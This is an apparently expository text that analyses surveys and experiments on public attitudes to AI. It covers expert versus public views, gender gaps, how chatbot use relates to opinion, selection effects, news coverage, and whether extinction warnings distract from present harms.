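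The same is true of the averages over all scenarios. If the experts used the public's weights, their average opinion would be about 0, slightly more favourable than the −4 they gave. So the weights can't explain why experts like AI better. Of the 20 points that would then separate the groups, about 14 come from the experts seeing more benefit and 6 from their seeing less risk. The headline about halves and thirds wrongly draws attention to the weights instead of these differences.

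The study by Brauner and colleagues doesn't support the idea that experts are indifferent to danger. When it compared scenarios instead of people, experts disliked risky developments about as much as the public did, with risk weighted at −0.48 for experts and −0.50 for the public. But experts who saw more risk in AI generally than their colleagues did were not much more negative about it.

The equations also can't show that people form an opinion by adding up risks and benefits. If Finucane and colleagues are right, people often start with a feeling about AI and then choose risk and benefit ratings to match it. Risk and benefit ratings together accounted for 82% of the variation in the public's overall opinions and 55% in the experts'. The high figure for the public is what we would expect if all three ratings came from the same feeling.

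### Worse for society than for oneself

Americans expect AI to treat society worse than it treats them. In the October 2026 ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally, and 42% said it was good for society. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) had asked what effect AI would have over the next twenty years:

| | Positive for them | Negative for them | Positive for society | Negative for society |
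|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 23% | 31% | 16% | 40% |
| Men | 29% | 27% | 22% | 36% |
| Women | 17% | 33% | 11% | 43% |

Subtracting the negative answers from the positive ones gives −8 for people's own lives and −24 for society, a gap of 16 points. The gap is the same for men and women, although women are more negative on both questions. The ABC poll, which asked about the present, also found a 16-point gap.

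One explanation is that people are too optimistic about their own risk. A smoker may accept that smoking causes cancer and still believe he won't get it. A bookkeeper might expect AI to replace bookkeepers in general but assume her own employer will keep her.

A simpler explanation is that people know their own lives firsthand and learn about everyone else's from the news. Someone who uses AI to plan meals can see that it has done her no harm. She learns about its effect on society mostly from reports of deepfakes, layoffs and cheating students, because journalists report problems more often than uneventful use.

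It is also possible that nobody is mistaken. If AI made 80 out of 100 workers better off by $1,000 a year each and put the other 20 out of work, at a loss of $30,000 each, the group would gain $80,000 and lose $600,000. All 100 could correctly say that AI was bad for the group, including the 80 who could correctly say that it was good for them.

The ABC poll is some evidence against optimism as the main cause. Wishful thinking is easier about the next twenty years than about the present, so optimism should have made the gap larger in Pew's survey than in ABC's, and it didn't. But if people simply knew more about their own lives, they should be surer about them, and in Pew's survey 19% were not sure how AI would affect them personally, compared with 13% who were not sure how it would affect society.

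The Aachen survey contains a similar gap. The German public rated it likely that AI would destroy many jobs (46) but unlikely that it would threaten their own professional future (−18). The experts' ratings were even further apart, at 57 and −28. The experts don't depend on the news for their knowledge of AI, so news coverage can't be the whole explanation. Neither group was necessarily too optimistic, because the experts may be right that people who understand AI will keep their jobs, and some of the public sample were old enough to have retired.

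A better test would ask people about their workplace and town as well as themselves and the country. If people are optimistic only about themselves, their answers should become much more pessimistic as soon as the question is about anyone else. If their answers depend on what they know first-hand, pessimism should increase gradually from themselves to their workplace, town and country. Until someone runs that test, differences in knowledge and in who gets hurt are enough to explain most of the gap, though optimism may well add to it.

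None of these explanations applies to extinction, which would kill the respondent too. Someone who says AI will be good for her but bad for society can't be expecting it to kill everyone in the period she has in mind. The gap therefore mostly reflects opinions about jobs, fraud, education and other harms that some people can escape.

### Why some people worry more than others

Slovic's scales help explain why people fear one hazard more than another, but they are less helpful in explaining why two people disagree about the same hazard. Rafe and colleagues studied such disagreement by sorting 5,255 American adults from a Pew survey into groups with similar answers to nine questions about AI. The largest group, at 43%, was concerned but pragmatic, and 29% were in a group the researchers called "Extreme Alarm". People who were more concerned about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and other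 road dangers as more serious problems where they lived.

Driving is a very familiar risk, so the novelty of AI can't explain that link. Rafe and colleagues attribute it to people's general outlook, which they carry from one danger to another. The link might also come from a habit of choosing the stronger answers in surveys. In either case, some apparent worry about AI would exist whatever the facts about AI were.

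Women's greater concern about AI is one of the most consistent findings in the surveys. Pew Research Center found that 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues looked for the cause in a survey of 3,049 Americans and Canadians from YouGov's opt-in panel. They attributed the gap mainly to women's greater aversion to risk and greater exposure to economic harm from AI, according to *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

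Borwein's team measured risk aversion by asking people whether they would prefer $1,000 for certain or a 50% chance of $2,000. Both are worth $1,000 on average, so choosing the certain money shows a dislike of uncertainty. The team inferred exposure from people's education and field of work rather than measuring it directly.

They also ran an experiment in which participants read about a company adopting generative AI. The researchers varied the stated probability that its workers would benefit overall. As it fell, women's support for the plan fell faster than men's. According to Northeastern Global News (2026), published by Magistro's university, women were more sceptical than men only when the economic results were uncertain. The experiment is better evidence than the rest of the survey because men and women responded to the same stated probability.

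The evidence that job exposure to AI causes the difference between women's and men's views is weaker. Fortune (2026) reports that women considered AI riskier than men did whether AI was likely to complement their jobs or automate them. If exposure were the only cause, the difference should have disappeared among people with similarly exposed jobs.

The size of the gap between men and women is unclear from the reports. Women in Academia Report's *Gender Differences in AI Skepticism Connected to Risk-Aversion in Women* (2026) reports that women are "11 percent more likely" to say that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. If 40% of men said so, the figure for women could be 44% (11 percent more) or 51% (11 percentage points more).

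A lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason women worry more about AI than men. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, a study of anxiety about AI, found that women reported more anxiety, less knowledge and less use than men. But Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that women were still more negative even though nearly as many women as men used chatbots (47% and 50%), after an 11-point gap in 2024. Men were more likely to use chatbots daily (27% against 20%) and to have heard a lot about AI. However, Pew also reports that women are more negative than men among AI experts, who all know the subject well.

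Aversion to risk is different from a belief that harm is likely. A man and a woman may agree that they each have a 20% chance of losing their job, but she may call AI riskier because she finds that chance less acceptable. In the Aachen study, 78% of the experts were men, compared with 48% of the public sample, so part of the difference between the two groups may have come from gender rather than expertise.

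## How using a chatbot affects opinion of AI

People who use AI often have a much better opinion of it than people who never use it. In October 2026 YouGov published a survey that asked American adults whether AI's impact on society had been positive or negative. Search Engine Journal gives the answers according to how often people use AI tools:

| Use of AI tools | Positive impact on society | Negative impact on society |
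|---|---|---|
| At least once a week | 52% | 22% |
| At least once a month, but not weekly | 25% | 42% |
| Less than once a month | 10% | 61% |
| Never | 6% | 75% |
| All adults | 35% | 39% |

Other pollsters have found the same pattern. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in Chapman University's survey of American fears, people who used AI a lot worried about it less. Gallup and Microsoft surveyed people in 37 countries and found that more frequent users generally trusted AI's answers more and felt better about it. But Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, said in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) that nobody knows which causes which. Experience may make people comfortable with AI, or people already comfortable with it may be more willing to use it. YouGov analyst Rishad Dsouza gave the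 same warning about the figures in the table.

Gault reports that people generally felt better about AI in countries where more of them used it, but the United States was an exception, and Canada, Britain and the Netherlands were also among the most worried countries. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the opposite correlation, with more negative views where adoption is higher. Countries also differ in wealth, news coverage and trust in government, so neither pattern shows how using a chatbot affects a person's opinion of AI.

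### How a gap can arise when nobody changes their mind

People mostly choose whether to use AI, and those who like it are more likely to use it. Statisticians call this a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joins them rather than from the effects of joining.

Imagine 100 people, of whom 50 like AI and 50 don't, and suppose that using it never changes anyone's opinion. If 80% of the people who like AI use it, and 30% of those who dislike it do, the numbers are:

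| | Like AI | Dislike AI | Total | Share who like AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 40 | 15 | 55 | 73% |
| Don't use AI | 10 | 35 | 45 | 22% |

A pollster would find that users were 51 points more favourable than non-users, even though use had no effect on anybody.

The rates in this example are invented, but they are close to the real ones. YouGov found that 55% of adults use AI at least weekly and that 52% of those users call its impact positive. Weekly users with a good opinion of AI are therefore 0.55 × 52, or about 29%, of all adults. Since 35% of all adults call the impact positive, about 82% of the people with a good opinion of AI use it weekly. Another 22% of weekly users call the impact negative, which is 0.55 × 22, or about 12%, of all adults. Since 39% of all adults call it negative, about 31% of the people with a bad opinion use AI weekly. Selection alone could therefore produce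 the whole gap, but the figures would look the same if people had started using AI for other reasons and then come to like it.

Some of the gap probably comes from circumstances that encourage both use and approval. Half of American workers with a college degree use AI at work, compared with 22% of those without one, according to a Quinnipiac poll reported in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. A graduate in a well-paid office job may have more tasks that a chatbot can help with and more reason to expect to benefit from AI.

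Selection also makes it risky to compare users in one year with users in another. Suppose AI spreads among the same 100 people until 45 of those who like it and 30 of those who don't are using it. The share of users who like AI falls from 73% to 60% (45 out of 75), and the share of non-users who like it falls from 22% to 20% (5 out of 25). A journalist could report that both users and non-users had turned against AI, even though none of the 100 people had changed their mind.

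### Experiments that assign people to use ChatGPT

Researchers can remove the selection effect by deciding at random who uses a chatbot. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, did so in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 to use ChatGPT on three tasks and told the other 537 to do the same tasks without it. Participants improved an email about a dispute at work, judged the persuasiveness of two opposing texts, and answered questions about a complicated passage. They then completed a survey about AI, their jobs and government policy. Half finished the tasks and survey within about 28 minutes.

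The ChatGPT group was 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that people like them would benefit from AI and that AI had more benefits than drawbacks. It was 7 to 10 points less likely to say that AI was a serious threat to humanity or that the government should limit some forms of it. Fear of losing one's job to technology was about the same in both groups. These results contradicted both parts of the prediction the researchers had registered before the experiment, that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI.

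This is good evidence that using a chatbot can itself reassure people, as the affect heuristic would predict, but the effect is small compared with the gap in YouGov's survey. Weekly users there were 46 points more likely than people who never use AI to call its impact positive. Even if the largest improvement in the experiment, 8 points, were permanent, it would account for only about a sixth of that. The measurement is also imprecise. With groups of this size, and an answer that about half of people give, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is:

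1.96 × √( 0.25/504 + 0.25/537 ) = 0.061, or about 6 points

So if the measured effect is 8 points, the true one could plausibly be anything from 2 to 14.

The true effect of everyday use could be larger or smaller than this. Everyone in the experiment had a ChatGPT account, so even the people who did the tasks unaided had some idea of what it could do. Complete beginners might have been more impressed, although many participants were close to beginners, since only 30% used ChatGPT weekly and 23% never used it. But participants gave their opinions minutes after the tasks, and the good impression may have worn off by the following week. People who had refused to open an account might also have reacted differently.

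### More help for workers, fewer limits on AI

Using ChatGPT also changed what people wanted the government to do. Haslberger and colleagues found less support for limits on AI in the ChatGPT group, but more support for government training programmes. They found weaker signs of more support for job guarantees and unemployment benefits. People in that group also placed themselves further to the political left, but this may overstate the change, because they had just expressed support for left-wing policies and may have wanted to be consistent.

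The researchers think this happened because people who used ChatGPT expected to gain from AI but thought others would lose, and wanted the government to help those others. If so, using a chatbot can make a person both less worried about AI and more willing to act on one of its harms. A survey with questions only about limits on AI would not measure the second change.

The experience also made some people more anxious, which the average does not show. Among participants without a university degree, 14% of those who used ChatGPT thought it likely that they would lose their job because of poor technological skills or to someone with better ones, compared with 6% of those who worked without it. For graduates, the figure was 8% with ChatGPT and 11% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People without degrees may have seen how much a skilled user could do with ChatGPT and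 doubted that they would keep up. However, the researchers compared several subgroups on many questions, and any study that does so will find some differences of this size by chance.

The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) notes that ChatGPT was still new during the study and that people may see more risk to their own jobs as companies use AI more widely. ChatGPT in July 2023 was also far less capable than the systems available in 2026. A person may find it less reassuring to see an AI agent complete a day of her work in an hour than to get help with an email.

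### Other studies of exposure

How people use a chatbot also seems to affect their opinion of AI. In *Use matters*, Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025) had groups of people use ChatGPT in different ways over three 20-minute laboratory sessions. Simply using ChatGPT made people more accepting of AI, but the effect was greater when the researchers guided them to explore it without a practical purpose. This exploration also encouraged what the researchers call solutionism, the belief that technology can solve all the world's major problems.

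People mainly use chatbots to search for information. If the laboratory result holds outside the laboratory, people who look up recipes may change their minds less than people who spend an evening discussing the future with ChatGPT. Accepting AI is also compatible with worrying about its long-run risks. Someone who comes to believe that AI will soon be able to solve any problem has accepted one premise of that worry, that AI will become extremely powerful.

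Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano also used random assignment in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. In June 2023 they recruited 402 US residents online. One group talked to ChatGPT, Replika or Anima for at least ten minutes before answering questions, and the other group only answered the questions. *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Guingrich and Graziano emphasise their findings on personality rather than the effect of the conversation. People who were lonelier or more neurotic tended to have a worse opinion of AI's impact, and people who were more familiar with technology tended to have a better one. These links are another reason why the opinions of users and non-users might differ before either group uses a chatbot.

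Danish researchers surveyed 5,899 people about AI in healthcare in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and surveyed the same people again in 2024. In 2022, 40% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, 3% thought the risks were greater, and 37% were unsure. The researchers did not assign anyone to use ChatGPT, but by 2024 a fifth of the participants had used it. Among those who had been unsure, users were more likely than non-users to have decided that the benefits were greater (odds ratio 3.21).

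An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of the unsure non-users had come to see a net benefit, their odds would be 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. The users' odds would be 3.21 times as high, or 1.38, which corresponds to a share of about 58%. The 30% is hypothetical, but the difference between the groups was substantial.

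The Danish researchers knew what people thought before ChatGPT existed, so they could compare users and non-users who had started with the same opinion. But two people who were both unsure in 2022 could still have differed in curiosity or in their general attitude to technology, and the more curious one would have been more likely both to try ChatGPT and to warm to medical AI. The results also don't show that ChatGPT wins over people who already think AI is dangerous, because the clearest shift was among people with no settled opinion and few of the Danes had seen AI as dangerous to begin with.

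These studies suggest that trying a chatbot for the first time somewhat improves people's opinion of AI on average. They provide little evidence about the effect of using one every day for years, as many people now do. Researchers could study this by offering a long subscription to randomly chosen non-users and comparing their opinions a year later with those of people who did not receive the offer.

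### Frequent users still worry

Regular use does not seem to make people much less worried about AI. In the summer of 2026, a team led by researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 adults from an opt-in sample. In the resulting report, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 48% of daily users described themselves as worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Daily users made up 27% of adults, so the figure for everyone else must have been about (50 − 0.27 × 48) ÷ 0.73, or 51%. A three-point difference is too small to matter much in a survey of this type.

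The Rutgers finding and YouGov's finding that frequent users are far more positive can both be true, because YouGov asked for an overall verdict on AI's impact, while the Rutgers team asked about a feeling. Someone may think that AI has done more good than harm so far and still worry about where it is heading. In the Quinnipiac poll reported by The Decoder, 80% of Americans were concerned about AI and 35% were excited about it. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults must have been both.

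Frequent users may be able to judge some kinds of risk better than other kinds. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 123 American chatbot users in December 2024 for *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*. They found that people who used chatbots more often trusted them more and saw less risk in using them. The survey covered the risk that a chatbot would produce stereotypes, offensive language, false information or unhelpful answers. The researchers left out malicious use and economic harm because users can't observe those in a conversation.

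For the risks the study did include, frequent users may have learned from experience. Someone who has had a thousand conversations with ChatGPT without being insulted has good reason to think the next one is unlikely to contain an insult. Those conversations are much weaker evidence about job losses or loss of control. It is also possible that people who kept getting bad answers stopped using chatbots, leaving the satisfied ones as frequent users. The sample is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

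### Confidence grows faster than knowledge

People who use AI every day are also more confident that they understand it. The Rutgers team found that 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when the researchers asked people to judge whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, daily users got 49% right on average, and adults as a whole got 48%.

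On a 12-question test, that is a difference of about a tenth of a question. Random guessing would get 50% right on average, so neither group did better than chance, unless the test had a "don't know" option that counted as wrong. The statements may have been unusually tricky, and frequent users might have done better on a test of practical skills, such as writing good instructions or noticing a made-up reference. But these results don't support the idea that people learn how AI works by using it.

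Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concluded that "use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". She may well be right, but the survey compares different people, so confident people may simply start using AI sooner. Changes over time are slightly better evidence for her conclusion. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, while the share who said they understood the basics rose from 50% to 59%.

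Confidence without knowledge could make users too dismissive of AI risk or too alarmed by it. One user might dismiss a warning because ChatGPT has never done anything alarming to him, while another might be sure that it is already conscious and plotting. This lack of knowledge also means that frequent users aren't halfway between the public and AI experts. Nearly all the experts in Pew's survey had used chatbots, but they had also studied how the systems work, which the daily users in the Rutgers survey apparently hadn't learned from use.

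### Young adults use chatbots most and expect more harm

Age differences are further evidence against the idea that using chatbots simply makes people less worried about AI. Adults under 30 are the age group most likely to use chatbots and most likely to expect AI to harm society, according to Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Pew's figures and cover only chatbot users.

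| Age | Ever use chatbots | Use them daily | Expect AI to harm society | Expect AI to benefit society | Users who say chatbots help their creativity | Users who say chatbots hurt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 48% | 14% | 38% | 30% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 39% | 17% | 44% | 23% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 38% | 18% | 48% | 17% |
| 65+ | 23% | 7% | 35% | 15% | 43% | 9% |

Older people are more often unsure, but that doesn't explain why adults under 30 are more likely to expect harm. Among people who expected either harm or benefit, 77% of those under 30 expected harm, compared with about 70% in each of the older groups.

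Using chatbots could still reassure people within every age group. Suppose that users are 10 points less likely to expect harm than non-users of the same age, with 45% of young users and 55% of young non-users expecting it, against 27% and 37% of those aged 65 and over. Since two-thirds of young adults and 23% of the oldest group use chatbots, the overall figures would be 48% for young adults (0.66 × 45 + 0.34 × 55) and 35% for the oldest group (0.23 × 27 + 0.77 × 37), which are the figures Pew found. The age pattern is therefore compatible with a calming effect, but other influences must outweigh any such effect.

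One of those influences is probably work. The Decoder reports that 81% of Generation Z (born between 1997 and 2008) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 66% of baby boomers. Only 21% of employed members of Generation Z used AI at work, compared with 37% of millennials and 39% of Generation X. Many young people know AI from their studies and leisure, and will soon be looking for the junior jobs they think it will replace. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, Krugman describes students loudly booing a graduation speaker who welcomed the arrival of AI, and says there have been several similar incidents.

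Young users also seem to have worse experiences with chatbots. Three in ten told Pew that chatbots hurt their creativity, a much larger share than among older users. They may have become more worried because of something they noticed while using chatbots, such as that they could no longer start an essay without ChatGPT. But this evidence is only their own opinion of their creativity, and young people who already disliked AI may have been more likely to blame it.

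Surveys differ on whether younger adults are more negative about AI. In YouGov (2024), 36% of adults under 45 expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 19% of older adults. In December 2025 YouGov still described younger adults as more optimistic. But Pew and the October 2026 poll by ABC News and its partners both found that adults under 30 are the most negative. Both used probability samples, which deserve more weight than YouGov's opt-in panel.

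The size of the difference between generations depends on the question. When Quinnipiac asked in March 2026 whether people were concerned about AI at all, between 78% and 82% of each generation said they were. But none of the recent probability surveys suggests that the generation with the most chatbot experience is the least concerned. In responses to Pew's yearly question, concern among adults under 30 also rose sharply after 2024, while more of them started using chatbots.

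### Why worried people use AI anyway

Worry seems to have little effect on whether people use AI. In YouGov's October 2026 survey, 89% of American adults had at least one concern about using it. Of those with concerns, 55% used AI at least weekly, compared with 61% of those without. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of British people use it every week despite their concerns.

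The six-point difference probably understates how much worry matters, because the 89% who have a concern include people who are mildly annoyed by wrong answers as well as people who expect a catastrophe. The difference is much larger when people are divided by their overall opinion of AI. About 82% of those who call its impact positive use it weekly, compared with about 31% of those who call it negative. Worry keeping people away doesn't account for all of that 51-point difference, since some people may have a bad opinion of AI partly because they have never found it useful.

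Specific concerns keep some people from using AI. About half of the American non-users in Pew's survey say worry about personal information is a major reason, and about half say the same of distrust of the answers. But many people with these concerns use AI anyway. Privacy was the most common concern in the YouGov survey, shared by 63% of adults. Since 55% of adults use AI weekly, at least 18% must both worry about privacy and use AI every week. People's stated reasons are also an imperfect guide to their behaviour. A retired man who has never needed a chatbot may say "privacy" when a pollster offers it as an answer.

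People who share these concerns can often reduce the danger while still using a chatbot, for example by keeping their bank details out of the conversation and checking any answer that matters. In YouGov's December 2025 survey, 68% of respondents said they wouldn't let AI act without their specific approval. The Rutgers team found that fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make final decisions without human supervision about hiring, loans, parole or priority for medical procedures. So concern may affect how people use AI more than whether they use it.

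Other dangers don't become smaller when one person stops using AI. If an illustrator expects image generators to ruin her trade, closing her ChatGPT account won't save it, and she will lose whatever help the chatbot gives her with invoices. She benefits from using it right away, while the harm she fears depends on what millions of other people and a few companies do. Her continued use therefore doesn't show that her worry is insincere.

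Many people also have little choice about using AI. In the Rutgers survey, 44% of employed adults used AI for work and 31% said their job required it. If everyone whose job requires AI does use it, about seven in ten of those who use it for work have to. These workers count as users in polls even if they resent the software. Compulsory use should weaken the selection effect over time, because it brings in people who would not have chosen to use AI.

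The journalist Will Douglas Heaven suggested another explanation in an October 2026 article for MIT Technology Review. He argued that people resent the technology less than "the relentless drive of the companies behind it" to push it on them, as Search Engine Journal quotes him. He compared AI with social media, which billions of people joined even as anger grew at the companies that ran it. In the YouGov survey, 48% of adults said they didn't trust AI companies, and in Quinnipiac's March poll, only 5% believed that the organisations leading AI development represented their interests.

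The Japanese edition of Heaven's article, MIT Technology Review's *米国で広がるAIへの反感、本当に嫌われているのは何か？*, cites a Gallup poll from May 2026 in which 71% of Americans opposed a new AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a new nuclear power station. Someone who opposes a data centre for fear of a higher electricity bill can use a free chatbot without contradiction.

But distrust of companies can't be the whole explanation. More people in the YouGov survey were concerned about becoming over-reliant on AI (53%) than about the companies, and that concern would remain if a charity ran ChatGPT. Newsroom America also reports that Heaven doubts that the people who dislike AI and the people who use it are two separate groups. The YouGov figures only partly support him. About 12% of adults, or tens of millions of people, use AI every week and call its impact on society negative. But they are under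 a third of those with a negative opinion, and most of the rest use AI rarely or never.

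## How news, warnings, trust and party shape opinion

Few people have seen an AI system do anything dangerous, so most of what the public believes about AI's dangers comes from journalists, scientists, company heads and politicians. Researchers have measured some of these influences, though seldom over more than a few months.

### Did the news create a panic?

Sociologists call a burst of intense, mostly hostile debate about a supposed threat a "moral panic". Concern rises suddenly, people broadly agree on what is to blame, and they greatly overestimate the threat. Theories of moral panic usually hold the news media partly responsible. In early 2023, ChatGPT looked like a strong candidate for the next moral panic.

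In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) looked for a moral panic about ChatGPT in the Netherlands. They surveyed the same people several times between January and October 2023, asking whether they had heard of ChatGPT, how much it would affect society, and whether it would make society worse or better. They also collected 2,056 articles that mentioned ChatGPT from Dutch newspapers and news sites, and used software to classify each sentence about it as negative, neutral or positive. They measured an article's tone as its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones.

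The researchers then estimated what each person had probably read in the four weeks before each survey:

exposure = sum over all outlets of (days read per week × number of articles × average tone)

Suppose a woman reads a newspaper seven days a week and visits a news site two days a week. The newspaper has published 20 articles with an average tone of −0.2, and the site has published 10 with an average tone of +0.1. Her exposure is 7 × 20 × (−0.2) + 2 × 10 × 0.1, or −26. If negative news worsens people's opinions, she should think less of ChatGPT at the next survey than someone who held the same opinion at the previous survey but read more positive coverage.

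People learned from the news that ChatGPT existed. The share who had heard of it rose from 56% at the start of the year to 88% by the autumn, though repeated survey questions about it may have contributed to the rise. Among people who hadn't yet heard of it, the researchers' model predicted that 54% of those with high exposure to articles about ChatGPT would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure. But the tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society worse.

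People also did not panic about ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 (worse) to 7 (better), the average opinion of its effect on society was 3.58 in January and February, 3.32 in March and April, and 3.59 in September and October. The spring dip came at about the time of the open letter asking for a pause in AI development. However, the researchers asked only people who had heard of ChatGPT, so the spring average included many who had only recently heard of it. The overall tone of the news coverage showed no trend, and the share of negative sentences fell.

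This is a weak test of whether news can alarm people. If most outlets write about ChatGPT in a similar tone, their readers have had similar exposure, so comparing them won't reveal the effect of the coverage. The formula also counts every article in a person's newspaper as read, including those they skipped, and this kind of error makes a real effect look smaller. The collection left out articles about human extinction that didn't mention ChatGPT. The results count against the idea that Dutch newspapers increased fear of chatbots in 2023, but they can't show whether coverage caused the jump in American concern that year.

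### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics accept that warnings affect opinion but think they make people worry about the wrong things. Alex Hanna, a researcher who studies the labour behind AI systems, and the linguist Emily Bender make this case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argue that the real threats are existing ones, such as wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, and that talk of extinction misdirects regulators' attention. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this objection, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering".

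The objection claims, in part, that hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain.

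Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of the writing would be similar across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened.

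| Effect of the catastrophe headlines on ratings of | Scale | Study 1, February 2024 | Study 2, May 2024 | Study 3, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

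The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. The effect was a modest increase of 0.28 on a five-point scale, which is what we would see if 28 in every 100 people moved up one step and the rest didn't move.

Only the −0.42 in the last row supports the distraction objection. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and if the headlines had no effect, about three or four of the 69 tests would still be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. After they corrected for this, the −0.42 fell just short of significance. Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a slight change in the opposite direction. The two results average to a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter even if it were real.

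Reading about extinction does not seem to make people much less worried about bias or misinformation, at least when they are asked a few minutes later. It may even make them slightly more worried (+0.18 in Study 1). Someone who learns that AI could escape human control may find it easier to believe that AI could also discriminate against job applicants. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that this is normal and that the claim that one worry distracts from others "simply is not true".

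That conclusion goes too far, because a participant can rate both extinction and deepfakes 9 out of 10, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings a year has to divide them among topics. If it holds four on extinction, it has six left for everything else, even if no member has become less worried about deepfakes. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords was concerned about distraction among policymakers. Hanna and Bender were also largely concerned with regulators.

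*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also treats the experiments as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but says they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes likewise said only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. To test the rest of the objection, researchers would have to study budgets and legislative agendas before and after prominent warnings.

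### An hour of argument at Harvard

A longer argument might change opinions more than five headlines, which take a minute or two to read. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an attempt to test this. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

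Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. They used a version of AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment, with an instruction to assume companies could proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the change look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. People who said they had known little about the subject changed the most:

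| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table fits two explanations. The argument may be strong, and newcomers had the most to learn from it, or newcomers may not yet have heard the best replies to it, which better-informed people already knew. The fall among experts comes from just two people. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, so someone impressed by the talk may have decided that she had known very little before it.

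There was no control group, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the argument. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give the answer he would like, even anonymously. Another 40 people answered before the event but not after. Counting their estimates as unchanged would lower the average rise from 6.4 points to 4.4. A better test would invite twice as many people as the hall could hold, admit half of them at random, and survey everyone afterwards.

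The audience was also unusually receptive. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with 59% of American adults in the 2023 Rethink Priorities survey. People who choose to attend a talk about a book with this title may be easier to persuade than other people, or they may be harder to persuade, since many of them had little room left to become more worried.

### Why a message may persuade without mobilising

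People who believe a danger is serious don't necessarily do anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages about AI would get people to sign a petition or contact their representative. They work for organisations that want the public to demand stronger rules for AI, and they take the risk of extinction seriously.

In October 2025, researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and saw each message about three times. This method, called MaxDiff, stops people from rating everything highly.

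Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they came fourth of the six.

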